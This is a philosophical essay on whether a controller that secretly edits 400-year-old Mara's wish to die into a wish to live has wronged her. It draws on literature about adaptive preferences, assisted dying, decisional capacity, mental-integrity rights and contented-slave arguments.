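### A wish with nothing wrong in it

Perhaps how Mara regards her wish matters less than whether it is a good one to have. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen came to adaptive preferences by studying poverty and inequality between the sexes. They worry that people get used to conditions that are bad for them, and that a government that looks only at preferences will see no reason to change anything. LibreTexts describes the result as more subjective well-being than someone's objective circumstances warrant. Nussbaum and Sen therefore judge how people are doing by their capabilities, which are what they are actually able to do and be. Khader's *Adaptive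 Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) applies a similar idea to single preferences. Roughly, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for her flourishing, and she might well give it up after thinking it over in better conditions.

A wish to live seems to pass Khader's test easily, since it is hardly at odds with flourishing. Anyone who applies the test to Mara will first suspect her old wish to die. But she might still be more satisfied than her circumstances warrant, if the controller left her life tedious and only stopped her from minding.

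Nussbaum's own list of capabilities supports the controller less than one might expect. The first item is being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length, a point Mara passed more than three centuries ago. The list also concerns what people are able to do, and Mara was already able to live. Another item, practical reason, includes being able to reflect critically on the planning of one's own life, and Mara presumably did this when she concluded that hers should end. Someone who accepts the list could therefore approve of the new wish and condemn the edit for overriding her practical reason.

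Breakey doubts that the capability theorists' examples show changed preferences. Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Vasanti never came to prefer being abused. Breakey calls this resignation, in which people keep their preferences but learn that nothing they want makes any difference, or that what they want doesn't matter. If the controller had kept refusing Mara for long enough, she could have become resigned too, no longer asking to die but still wanting to. The edited Mara isn't resigned, so this criticism of Nussbaum doesn't help explain what is wrong with her wish.

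Enoch has a more direct objection to judging preferences by their content. Suppose someone wants something bad, and other people use unjust means to make her want something better. Nothing is now wrong with what she wants, but Enoch thinks her preference plainly still has an "autonomy deficit", a term he takes from Natalie Stoljar. A candid defender of the controller would describe what it did to Mara in almost the same way.

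The objection also applies in reverse, because a worrying preference can be autonomous. A woman might go short of food purely out of love for her husband, in a place where nobody expects it of her. Pettigrew uses the example of Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, who takes the leg when there is chicken and sits in the draught when there is one. If a man in a reasonably equal society had arrived at the same self-denying values by reflection, we might find him strange but almost admirable. The content of Mara's wish bears on whether it is good for her to have it, which is what the capability theorists mostly wanted to know about preferences, but it doesn't settle whether the wish is her own.

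### A wish that an injustice shaped

Enoch looks at the history of a preference. On his test, a preference is less than fully autonomous if it was shaped in the appropriate way by an injustice to the person who has it. Aesop's fox was unlucky, but nobody had wronged him. If the grapes had belonged to the fox and someone had unjustly taken them, his resulting indifference to them would have failed the test.

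The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some preferences that have an injustice in their past. Suppose a kidnapper keeps you for years in a room with a piano and little else. You come to love playing, and still love it after your release. The kidnapping was a terrible injustice, and you wouldn't have taken up the piano without it, but the injustice of your stay seems irrelevant to your love of playing. Enoch admits he can't give a rule for sorting these cases. He also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, so that a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice and the larger its part in forming the preference.

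If the edit wronged Mara, her wish to live falls far short of this standard. In Enoch's usual cases, an unjust society limits people's options and their desires adapt to those limits. Here the wrongful act produced the wish directly, and little else contributed to it. The wish would fall short even if the controller was right, all things considered, to save her life in this way. Enoch says that other considerations may outweigh an injustice, and so justify the action, without making the resulting preference autonomous. One could therefore approve of the edit and still hold that Mara's wish to live isn't fully hers.

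Mara might later make the wish her own. Enoch thinks that people can sometimes do this by endorsing a preference afterwards, perhaps only if they understand what was wrong with its origin. He also thinks the motives behind the endorsement mustn't have the same defect. If the edit is secret, Mara can't do this, because she doesn't know that anything was wrong with the wish's origin. Telling her about the edit gives her a chance if the controller left enough of her judgment alone. If the controller changed her judgment too, her endorsement has the same defect as the wish.

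If Mara requests the edit freely, it involves no injustice, so Enoch's main reason for doubting the wish no longer applies. In a footnote, he considers people who deliberately arrange to be less autonomous later, and he tends to think they are then not fully autonomous. Mara isn't asking to become less autonomous, though a sweeping enough edit might have that effect.

### The system that creates what it satisfies

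Pettigrew has two objections to Enoch's test. The first is that a preference can be autonomous even though oppression produced it. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his own problems. The man can't stop street attacks and police intimidation on his own, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value the shared work, and would choose it even if he could win by himself. His new preference is adaptive, and the oppression he faces led directly to it, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices now lack autonomy.

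In Pettigrew's other example, people believe men are born morally wise, so they never criticise or punish boys, but they correct girls who behave selfishly or cruelly. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society treats the women unjustly, but it would be odd to conclude that their good values aren't their own.

Mara could have had a history like the activist's. Suppose the controller had wrongly prevented her death and she had joined a campaign for the right to die. After ten years of meetings and friendships, she might have noticed that she no longer wanted to use the right she was fighting for. Her wish to live would have resulted from an injustice, but few people would deny that it was hers.

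The second objection is more serious. Enoch's test requires us to know whether the system that shaped a preference is unjust. Pettigrew suggests that part of what makes a system unjust is that people in it don't get what they want, or get it only because the system has distorted what they want. He then imagines a system that instils exactly the preferences it later satisfies. Everyone in it gets what they want, so whether it is unjust depends partly on whether their preferences are distorted. But on Enoch's account, that depends partly on whether the system is unjust, which makes the test circular.

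Pettigrew describes a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, and the roles open to men reward looking after themselves. The women grow up moderately altruistic and the men moderately self-centred. Neither outlook is bad or irrational, and everyone ends up in a role that suits them. He thinks the question of whether this society is oppressive may have no answer at all, rather than one that is hard to discover, because each of the facts that would settle it depends on the other. Enoch had dismissed harmony within a person because it could come from very deep oppression or from none. Pettigrew replies that the same is true of harmony between people and the system they live in.

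A controller that forbids Mara to die and then makes her want to live is a system of this kind with one person in it. Suppose that only an injustice could have distorted her wish to live, and that, since she is now getting what she wants, the arrangement could be unjust to her only if that wish is distorted. Then the arrangement is unjust if and only if her wish is distorted. A critic of the controller can consistently accept both claims, and a defender can consistently reject both. No further fact about Mara's satisfaction will decide between them.

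### Whether a right against editing breaks the circle

Both descriptions remain possible only if nothing else could make the arrangement unjust. Suppose Mara has a right not to be edited without her permission. Then the controller violated that right, whatever we think of the resulting wish, so U is true, and by Enoch's test D is true as well. Enoch needs an independent wrong in any case. He says it would be viciously circular for the injustice to consist in the same assault on autonomy that it is meant to explain, though an earlier violation of autonomy could explain a later deficit.

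Douglas's right against mental interference seems independent enough, because his narrow test depends only on whether the means are purely physical. We can apply it without deciding whether Mara's new wish is autonomous. A critic might reply that we would recognise such a right only because interference leaves people with desires that aren't their own, which would make the reasoning circular again. But Douglas thinks the current that lifted Lucien's spirits for a week wronged him, even though it hardly distorted his preferences.

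Mara's age also helps to break the circle. The men and women in Pettigrew's society grew up inside the system, so they have no earlier preferences for us to consult. Mara was 400 when the controller changed her. Whether it had her permission depends on what she had agreed to by that night, and the controller had not shaped any of that unless it had been steering her beforehand. Pettigrew's circle would be much harder to escape if the controller had raised her from infancy to love being alive. She would never have had a chance to refuse, but parents also shape children without their permission, so we would need a theory of what adults owe children before we could say whether it had wronged her.

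Those who reject a right against mental interference, as Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel do, need another explanation of how the controller wronged Mara. Her right over her own body may be enough if the controller physically intervened in her brain, but not if it showed her cheerful images for a year. The rule against dying may also have been unjust already. If Mara was entitled to end her life, the controller wronged her by preventing it, and then edited her because it wouldn't let her die. This would be an earlier violation of the kind that Enoch allows. But many of the controller's defenders will deny that she had this entitlement.

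### How the wish came about

A right against editing answers Pettigrew's second objection but not his first, since the activist's preference also came from injustice and still seems to be his own. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew looks for the difference in how a preference forms. In one example, Holt has never wanted children, but an unjust society penalises people without them and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in and has a child. Looking after the child changes Holt's mind, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective.

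Pettigrew contrasts Holt with someone who comes to have self-denying preferences because their family punished them for ever wanting anything. If this person offers you an ornament you have admired, he thinks it would be somewhat wrong to take it, even though they sincerely want you to have it. Both people were under unjust pressure, but Holt's came from long contact with a child, which left Holt free to decide what to make of it, while the threat of punishment left the other person much less free to choose their preferences. He says that installing preferences by involuntary hypnosis, the extreme case, would thwart a person's free agency entirely.

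An overnight edit belongs at that end too, whether or not the controller later admits to it. The controller could have left Mara more freedom, even while coercing her, by making her spend a year teaching children or restoring a forest and letting her draw her own conclusions. She would have had good reason to resent the lost year. But if she had finished it wanting to live, her wish would have had a history like Holt's. She might also have finished it still wanting to die, and a controller that won't accept that result has a motive to prefer the edit.

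None of this depends on whether Mara has adapted. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. The examples support him. Nobody minds if the teenager really does come to prefer philosophy to music, although that preference is adaptive. Even Colburn, who thinks adaptation always damages autonomy, thinks this because the cause of adaptation has to stay hidden. So the controller can't be defended on the grounds that it manipulated Mara and didn't cause adaptation in the strict sense.

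Breakey goes further and recommends one kind of adaptation, which he calls Hellenistic after the Stoics and Epicureans. It means giving up a desire because one's situation makes that desire unlikely to bring happiness. Unlike the fox, who changes his view of reality to suit his preferences, a person who adapts this way changes the preferences themselves. Breakey counts small efforts, such as burning photographs of a former lover, as well as years of Stoic discipline.

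Mara could have tried to give up the wish herself. If the controller was never going to let her die, the wish could bring her only disappointment and the strain of depending on someone else's decision. Epictetus taught that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master, so giving up the wish would have weakened the controller's power over her. When the controller removes the wish, she reaches much the same state of mind, but the argument from freedom now counts against the edit, because the controller could already withhold what she wanted and has now also decided what she wants. The requested edit is closer to what the Stoics had in mind, since Mara herself concludes that she would do better without the wish and gets help in losing it.

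Breakey also holds that a preference of this kind can guide what others do to the person who has it, but is a poor reason for deciding what opportunities other people should have. If the edited Mara concludes that nobody could reasonably want to die at 400, she makes the fox's mistake. The controller would make a similar mistake if it took her happiness as a reason to deny death to her neighbours.

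### Three versions of the edit

The table shows how Mara's new wish does on each test, assuming that the controller changed her judgment along with her wish and that editing her without permission wronged her.

| Test | Secret edit | Disclosed edit | Requested edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she free of influence that has to stay hidden? | Probably not | Yes, if she knows all of it and has reasons of her own to live | Yes, because she chose it openly |
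| Would she endorse the wish on reflection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the wish fit human flourishing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it free of shaping by injustice? | No | No, and her edited judgment can't repair this | Yes, if her request was free |
| Did the way it formed leave room for her agency? | No | No | Largely, since she used her agency in asking |
| Is it deliberate adaptation of the Stoic kind? | No | No | Nearly, with someone else doing the work |

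The secret edit passes only the endorsement and flourishing tests, and the controller can ensure that it passes both by editing more of Mara's mind to secure her endorsement and choosing what to put there so that she flourishes. Telling her the truth improves the result of only one test. It would help more after a narrower edit that left her old judgment intact, because she could then consider where her wish came from and perhaps make it her own. Asking her first improves nearly every result, but only if she requests the edit freely, which the rule against dying makes doubtful.

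These failures don't entitle anyone to act against Mara's wish to live. Enoch thinks that a preference with an unjust history has a weaker claim to protection from interference, but he also says that taking someone's preference less seriously because it is adaptive can itself be an attack on her sovereignty. Amy's parents wronged her, but taking away her tennis would still harm her. Similarly, believing that the controller wronged Mara doesn't entitle someone to secretly restore her old wish to die. The restored wish would match the one she once formed for herself, but she hasn't asked for it, and this time someone else would have produced it.

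## Whether the wish to die is itself distorted

The doubt about whether Mara's new wish to live is her own also applies to her old wish to die. Some causes can produce a wish to die without giving the person any reason to die. Depression, for example, can make a good life look worthless. If something like that had kept Mara wishing to die for twenty years, the controller removed a foreign desire from her mind instead of installing one.

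A defender of the controller can also apply the argument about Mara's gladness to her wish to die. Her thanks in the morning are weak evidence for the edit, because the edit produced them. Her twenty years of standing by her wish may be equally weak evidence that it is sound. If the condition that makes her want to die also makes the wish seem sound to her, she will endorse it whether or not it is. Asking her permission would then mean consulting a judgment that the condition had already affected, and waiting another twenty years would only produce the same answer. Doctors likewise treat delirious patients without first asking them to agree that they are delirious.

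The best case for calling the edit a cure is that the wish to die was itself distorted, but this works only if the edit repaired the distortion. Suppose the controller corrects the distortion and leaves the wish alone. If the distortion was sustaining the wish, the wish should fade without the controller editing it. If the wish survives, the distortion probably wasn't sustaining it, and the controller can no longer justify removing the wish as a cure. The exception is a wish that has become a habit and outlasts its cause, as a fear of dogs can persist after the dog that caused it is gone. But by then Mara's judgment would be sound again, so the controller could ask her whether she wanted the wish removed.

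What a cure has to repair therefore depends on where the wish came from. It may come from depression, from deprivation or captivity that someone could remedy, from adapting to a grim prospect, or from a settled judgment that one's life is complete. Mara is healthy by stipulation in the base case, but a real controller would have to find out whether the person is healthy, and a wish can have several of these sources at once.

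### Depression

Depression distorts a person's mood and, through it, her judgment, so a cure has to repair both. Removing only the wish to die would leave her still taking no pleasure in anything and still thinking herself worthless, but without the symptom most likely to bring her help. Current treatments, though limited, mostly target the depression.

*Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide* describes how hard it is to establish whether a patient's wish to die is a product of illness or a rational choice. A depressed person can also have real troubles, and a diagnosis doesn't show whether the wish came from those or from the depression. Treatment provides some evidence, because once the patient's mood has lifted, the doctor can ask again and the patient is free to give the same answer. The controller's edit destroys this evidence because it also determines the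 patient's answer.

### Deprivation and captivity

Braun's 2026 paper *Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice* discusses reports from Canada of disabled people who asked for an assisted death mainly because of poverty, inadequate housing or insufficient care. Some commentators think that such requests are tragic but autonomous, and that doctors should grant them. Braun disagrees, arguing that a request isn't voluntary enough to meet the high standard that assisted dying usually requires if the suffering behind it comes from an injustice that the state is responsible for and could remedy.

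Braun draws partly on baseline theories of coercion, which judge a proposal by comparing it with how the recipient would otherwise fare. If a man locks you in his cellar and offers you a blanket in exchange for your watch, the offer is good compared with a cold night in the cellar, but it is extortion compared with the freedom he owes you. Braun thinks a state can be in a similar position if it unjustly withholds resources from disabled people while making assisted death available to them. A controller would be in that position too if it had left Mara in a life it could easily have improved and then offered her the edit as relief.

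Colburn (2013), in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, argues that, paradoxically, most decisions to die undermine the autonomy of the people who make them, even if those people are competent and have all the facts. A decision is non-voluntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, as when a highwayman demands your money or your life. Non-voluntary decisions undermine a person's responsibility for what follows, and full autonomy requires that responsibility. Most people who decide to die do so to avoid pain, dependency or distress that really is unacceptable. Colburn's remedy is to improve the alternatives, so that nobody chooses death because everything else is intolerable. Colburn doesn't conclude that anyone should stop people from choosing death, since that would also prevent them from shaping the end of their lives as they think best.

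Schüklenk (2024), in *Rethinking Assisted Dying*, thinks that medical help to die should be open to anyone who has legal capacity and persistently asks for it. He objects to the assumption that poverty, old age or mental illness should deprive a capable person of that choice. He also thinks one can respect a request and still strongly criticize a society that offers too little support. A supporter of Schüklenk could tell Braun that refusing a poor woman's request leaves her just as poor and with one fewer choice. Braun could reply that a state that grants such requests has less reason to build the housing.

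Neither of them proposes changing what the woman wants. Doing so would combine the drawbacks of both policies, because she would stay as poor as if her request were refused, and the state would no longer face her complaint, as if the request had been granted.

In *Before we judge the preference*, a 2026 essay on health care preferences that people form under constraint, Heidarifar thinks this kind of debate starts in the wrong place, because overriding a patient's preference and accepting it at face value both treat the preference as the thing to judge. Heidarifar would first ask how the patient came to live in a world where that preference made sense, whether the patient had realistic alternatives, and, if not, what would have to change for other options to become livable. These questions don't always lead to the same decision, but they direct attention to the patient's conditions. Heidarifar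 points out that evaluating only the preference leaves those conditions unchanged. A controller who edits the preference also leaves them unchanged.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses figures from Amartya Sen that show how poorly contentment can reflect a person's circumstances. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although the widows were more often malnourished. An official who relied on complaints would have sent the doctors to the men. A controller that edited the widowers to feel as the widows did would have removed nearly all the complaints but left the malnutrition unchanged.

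The same paper separates two ways in which a preference can mislead. It may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or to what other people owe them. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may understand her own interests, but she is still entitled to food. Similarly, a prisoner who despairs may be right about how bad her life is. Anyone trying to cure her would have to change the captivity, the housing or the care, and then see whether she still wanted to die.

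In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) give an example that resembles the case of Lucien, except that an underlying problem remains. Your leg is sore after a half-marathon, and your housemate secretly uses magnets to quieten the parts of your brain that produce pain. You hurt less for days, but your leg is no better. Douglas and Forsberg think she wrongs you. She may also have harmed you, since the pain might have kept you off the leg.

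Doctors sometimes treat the person because they can't change the person's circumstances. The controller has less of an excuse, because an agent that can rewrite a mind overnight can probably also find someone housing, and it can certainly end a captivity that it is enforcing.

### Adapting to a grim prospect

The philosopher Jukka Varelius describes a patient who depends on life-supporting treatment. With proper care he could live several more years, and despite his illness he has been eager to. Then he learns that his mind will deteriorate until he can no longer understand what is happening to him. The news devastates him, and through an unconscious process he comes to prefer death. He asks his doctor to stop the treatment. Standard medical ethics and the law in most Western countries allow the doctor to comply if the request is autonomous. Varelius asks whether it is, because critics of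 unconscious adaptation usually object that it undermines autonomy.

If the request isn't autonomous, many others are in doubt too. A large share of requests to stop treatment must follow bad news, and few patients could say exactly how they came to change their minds. Doctors would have to investigate the history of each request, and might have to go on treating calm, well-informed people because of how they had become calm. But if the request is autonomous, an unconscious change of preference isn't enough to destroy autonomy, and critics of Mara's edit will need another objection, the obvious one being that someone else made the change.

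It would help to know what the patient would want if the prognosis were wrong. If he would again want to live, the prognosis may only have removed the option he liked best, and he may not have adapted at all in Enoch's sense. If he would now turn down even the clear-headed years, his preferences themselves seem to have changed, which is stranger, and his doctor should hesitate.

Colburn sees no reason to think that wishes to die are generally adaptive in this way. Where one might be, it should be fairly easy to check by making sure that the person knows the reasons for their decision and reflects on them, although this can be hard on someone already in distress. So curing Varelius's patient would mean improving his prognosis if medicine can, and otherwise helping him understand how he came to want to die. His doctor can tell him what seems to have happened and give him time to think about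 it, whereas an overnight edit would only replace one unconscious change with another.

Mara may wish to die because she has adapted to the prospect of several more centuries like the last one. If so, the controller could offer her a different kind of century and ask whether she would still wish to die.

### A settled judgment that life is complete

Some people who ask to die are not seriously ill. Schüklenk cites research from the Netherlands, where several hundred people, most of them elderly, asked for help to die because they were weary of life. About 30% of Dutch doctors have had a request from someone with no severe disease. Even among the seriously ill, pain matters less than campaigners tend to suggest. In Canada in 2021, 57.6% of people who had an assisted death cited poor pain control or fear of it, while 86.3% cited the loss of meaningful activities.

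By Colburn's standard, Mara's wish to die may be more voluntary than most. He sets an objective minimum for what counts as an acceptable alternative, and nothing in the base case suggests that her life falls below it. If her wish rests on a settled judgment, there is nothing to cure unless that judgment is wrong, and the ordinary way to correct a wrong judgment is to point out the mistake.

Schüklenk allows that it can be right to interfere with a capable person who would probably regret their decision on reflection. If they would remain committed to it, he says, interference only prolongs their suffering. This is a good argument against keeping Mara alive by force, but a weaker one against the edit, which ends her suffering and ensures that she will be horrified by what she used to want. Anyone who objects to the edit has to hold that a capable person's decision counts for more than the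 suffering the edit would spare her. Schüklenk probably does hold this, since he connects requests to die with the desire to live a self-directed life.

### Whether accepting death is sour grapes

Some philosophers think nearly everyone who makes peace with death is making a mistake. Linden, in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, reports an informal survey by the writer David Ewing Duncan, who asked some 30,000 people at his talks how long they would like to live, letting them imagine breakthroughs in anti-ageing medicine. About 60% chose 80 years, 30% chose 120, and fewer than 1% chose to live forever.

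At first Linden thought that people who said such things were only pretending, to comfort themselves and each other, but when he pressed them, they insisted that they meant it. He now thinks they have absorbed an attitude, found in Western culture from the Stoics to *Harry Potter*, that death is a fitting end to a full life. He calls this the Wise View and considers it false. If there is no afterlife, he says, death is simply awful. This amounts to a diagnosis of sour grapes in a whole culture, which calls death fitting because it cannot avoid it.

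Bernard Williams argued that a much longer life would become tedious. In *Should we want to die?*, an essay the University of Colorado Boulder published in April 2026, Fileva suspects that his view expresses an adaptive preference: we tell ourselves that our present lifespan is best because we can't extend it. She also points out that people worry about the price of life-extending treatments, which wouldn't bother them if they had no interest in living longer. And she thinks our sense of a fair lifespan is an accident of evolution, and that if we lived for thousands of years, as bristlecone pines do, we wouldn't think it greedy.

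Linden and Fileva may be right about where the attitude comes from, but explaining a belief doesn't refute it, since people sometimes take comfort in things that are true. Williams also gave arguments, and their strength doesn't depend on how he felt about the conclusion. The wish to live has an equally unflattering explanation. Schüklenk quotes Geoffrey Miller on the hardwired fears that make the human body fight for life at any cost. Natural selection would have given us those fears whether or not death was bad for us. If an attitude's origin were enough to discredit it, Linden's horror of death would be discredited along with his students' acceptance of it.

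The sour grapes diagnosis also fits Mara badly. Sour grapes leads people to belittle what they can't have, but Mara can live forever. She has already lived for 400 years, and the controller is insisting on more. She isn't allowed to die, so sour grapes should have led her to stop wanting to.

Linden might answer that attitudes can outlast the conditions that produced them. If Mara grew up among people who expected to die at 80, she could still hold their view of death in her fifth century. But she presumably wanted to live for most of the 380 years before her wish began, which would be odd if she had inherited an acceptance of death. In any case, she and Linden could argue about it.

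Fileva doesn't use her diagnosis against people in Mara's position. She wants people to have the option of a longer life, and she sees no reason why a virtuous person couldn't decline it on a particular day. She worries about people who choose to live another few centuries, regret it, and then find they can't stop, like someone who can't leave a cult.

### Capacity and compulsory treatment

Courts and doctors ask whether a patient has decision-making capacity and seldom try to decide whether her wish is distorted. *Assessment of decisional capacity* gives a widely used definition from Grisso and Appelbaum, under which the patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her own situation, reason about the options, and express a choice. Doctors normally presume that an adult has these abilities and test for them only if they have reason to doubt it,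 though many experts want a formal assessment whenever someone asks for help to die.

Depression can damage appreciation while leaving understanding intact. A patient may be able to repeat that most people with her condition recover, but be unable to believe that she might. This is one reason why seeming lucid isn't enough to establish capacity. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025), in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, warn that suicidal patients who are alert and oriented may still have significantly impaired capacity. But wanting to die can't be proof of incapacity, or every patient who wanted to die would be found to lack it.

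Capacity is also specific to each decision. *When may an adult woman with cognitive impairment still have capacity* describes a psychiatric inpatient in New South Wales who was being treated involuntarily but could still consent to an abortion. Mara faces two decisions, whether to die and whether to let someone change her mind. To treat her without consent, a controller would have to show that she lacked the capacity to make the second decision, even if it had already shown that she lacked the capacity to make the first.

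*Suicide risk assessment* describes a proposal by the psychiatrists Large and Ryan under which doctors may coerce a suicidal patient only if the patient lacks capacity, however high the risk appears. Many legal systems allow coercion more readily. The law in New South Wales allows involuntary treatment, without a finding of incapacity, of people whose mental illness may lead them to harm themselves or others. In Germany, according to DRZE's *Patient autonomy in psychiatry*, a 2013 law on coercive medication requires doctors to ask for consent first and counts treatment as necessary only if it can prevent major harm.

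The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law that December, tightens the rules in England and Wales on medicating detained patients who are capable of consenting but haven't done so. Under the Act, doctors may medicate these patients only if there is a "compelling reason" and an independent second doctor has certified that the treatment is appropriate. The doctor in charge must also have considered the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Most of the Act did not take effect immediately, as Local Government Lawyer's *The Mental Health Act 2025* explains.

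The safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because under the Act a compelling reason exists if no alternative treatment is available or if the patient hasn't consented to any of the alternatives. The safeguard therefore lets a detained patient avoid one treatment only by accepting another. Elsewhere in medicine, a capable patient can refuse them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia* describes a well-established right to refuse life-prolonging treatment, even when the reason is that one's life no longer seems to have value.

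None of these psychiatric laws would authorise Mara's edit, because they permit treatment for a mental disorder and she has none. The 2025 Act's rules on electroconvulsive therapy suggest how lawmakers might think about something closer to an edit. Doctors can give it to a capable patient who hasn't consented only in an emergency, when it is immediately necessary to save her life, or when it is reversible and immediately necessary to prevent a serious deterioration. An edit that nobody is ever going to reverse could meet only the first condition. Mara's edit doesn't meet it, because this controller can keep her alive without editing her.

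### Protection from a beneficial change

A controller might still ask why the law should protect Mara from something that made her happier. The best-known answer comes from the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. Their *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), which Douglas and Forsberg discuss at length, points out that cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. It proposes a right to mental self-determination. In later lecture slides, Merkel (2018) defines the protective half of this right as a right against any sufficiently weighty intervention in a person's mind that acts directly on the brain without their consent.

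Bublitz and Merkel argue partly from self-ownership. Many people think that we own our bodies, which is why a doctor can't operate on a capable patient against her will, however much good the operation would do. But a person's mind is even more central to who she is than her body, so anyone who accepts ownership of the body has a strong reason to accept ownership of the mind. It would then be odd if others could alter her mind against her will just because the change would benefit her.

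Douglas and Forsberg compare two cases involving a well-meaning barista. In one, she thinks a regular customer looks wheezy and secretly puts a mild asthma drug in his coffee, so he breathes more easily for a few hours. In the other, she thinks he looks a little down and secretly puts in a mild antidepressant, so his mood lifts for a few hours. She interferes with his body to about the same degree each time, but giving him the antidepressant seems to Douglas and Forsberg more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference. They don't claim to have established that the law should recognise a corresponding right, since enforcing it might cost too much, for example.

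Ienca and Andorno propose that an intervention threatens mental integrity only if it manipulates neural signals directly, without consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, rejects the harm requirement because it would leave out some of the clearest violations, such as secretly making people happier with small electric currents to the brain. He would also include indirect methods, since European human rights law already protects people's psychological integrity against threats and defamation. He thinks the right should cover any significant interference that the person hasn't agreed to.

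The European Court of Human Rights has not settled whether this is the law. It requires an interference to have "sufficiently adverse" effects, and a gain in happiness may not count as adverse. But the court sets a low bar for the body, where even taking a cheek swab against someone's will infringes the right to private life. A similar bar for the mind would easily cover the edit. (Human rights mostly bind states, so it would matter whether Mara's controller was a government or a private company.)

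International guidance supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that opposes any explicit or implicit coercion to use it, and any use of it for social control. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that people should be free to choose at any time whether to be subject to the technology, and that their consent must be free and informed. The recommendation, which isn't legally binding, also asks states to prohibit the use of neurotechnology to market to people in their sleep. Changing a sleeping person's wish to die is a much larger intrusion than marketing to her.

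A capable person needs the right most when someone else is sure that the change would do her good. If making her better off were enough to override the right, it would protect her only against harm, which she can often resist on other grounds. Whoever had the power to change minds would also decide what counted as better.

This right, like the one Douglas defends, isn't absolute. Ligthart requires any interference to be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and he accepts that medical necessity can justify treatment without consent. The less control an intervention leaves to the person, the stronger the justification has to be. A controller that edits Mara in her sleep leaves her no control, and it hasn't tried asking her, improving her life or arguing with her. The balance would be different for a severely depressed patient who had lost the capacity to decide, but it would then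 favour treating her depression.

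## What the contented slave shows and does not show

A slave may be content with slavery, because she has known nothing else or because someone has trained her to like it, but slavery is still wrong. This is philosophers' standard reply to the kind of argument a defender of the controller might make, that the edit is acceptable because Mara has no objection left by the morning. If contentment can't excuse slavery, perhaps it can't excuse the edit either. How far the reply works depends on what Mara and the slave have in common, and the best-known versions of the example are objections to quite different things.

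### A subject, a wife and a caste

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described freedom, roughly, as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later saw that, by that definition, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them out of every wish he meant to frustrate. When Berlin republished the lecture in 1969, he said instead that freedom depends on which doors are open to a person, whether or not he cares to go through them.

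By this measure, the edit leaves Mara's freedom unchanged. The controller allows nobody to die, so she couldn't die before the edit and still can't after it, though she no longer wants to. Berlin's point therefore defeats one defence of the controller, that Mara is now free because nothing prevents her from doing what she wants. It doesn't show that the controller wronged her by changing what she wants, since the edit didn't take away the option of dying.

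Thomas Hill's 1973 paper *Servility and Self-Respect* describes a wife who lives for her husband. She wears what he likes, entertains the people he wants to see and sleeps with him whenever he feels like it, and she is happy and proud to do it. Hill objects to her failure to understand that her wishes count as much as her husband's, not to doing things for someone you love. Her happiness doesn't answer this objection, because it results partly from that failure.

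Wanting to live isn't servile, and the edited Mara may stand up for herself in every other way. Hill's complaint could still apply to what she thinks of the edit. If she says that she is glad to be alive but that the controller should have asked, she knows what it owed her, as Dax Cowart knew what his doctors owed him. If she says that the decision was the controller's to make, and can't see why anyone would object, she sounds much like the deferential wife in Hill's example.

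In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds a caste of menial workers called Deltas. Nurses show Delta babies flowers and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up disliking nature and stay at their work. Recorded voices tell sleeping children how glad they are to belong to their own caste. The Deltas aren't appalled by this, but most readers are, partly because somebody decided what the Deltas would enjoy according to what the factories needed. But Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, admits that the example doesn't isolate this wrong from others. The nurses also hurt the babies, whereas the controller didn't hurt Mara.

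### Servants who enjoy the work

Artificial people are cleaner examples, because a designer could give them a love of service from the start, without shocks or slogans. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends making such people. We would find it odd if a robot adored the smell of fresh laundry, but the robot would probably think the same of our fondness for tea.

Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, develops the argument with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which builds people out of flesh or metal with whatever inborn desires the user selects. One button makes an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA, and it is hard to see why pressing it would be worse than visiting a fertility clinic. Another makes someone with no taste for tobacco and a passion for mathematics, both of which parents already try to encourage. A third makes a person who likes nothing better than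 helping others. If evolution had produced such people, nobody would think it wrong to give birth to one, and the machine can make an exact molecular copy of such a person. The most controversial buttons make people who love doing laundry or looking after sewers. Anyone who has accepted the other buttons needs a reason to refuse these, and Petersen can't find a good one, though he admits he sometimes feels there is something fishy about it.

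Mark Walker imagined a robot nanny built with a longing to look after your children in particular. He called it a happy slave, because its makers have robbed it of the ability to choose a plan of life and carry it out. Petersen replies that the family doesn't treat the nanny as a mere means, since the nanny is pursuing its own ends as well as theirs. He adds that if a servant ever reasoned itself out of loving the work, it would be wrong to make it continue.

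Mara's controller can't use this defence, which depends on Petersen's servants being free to resign. If Mara reasoned her way back to wanting to die fifty years from now, the controller's rule would require it to restrain her or edit her again.

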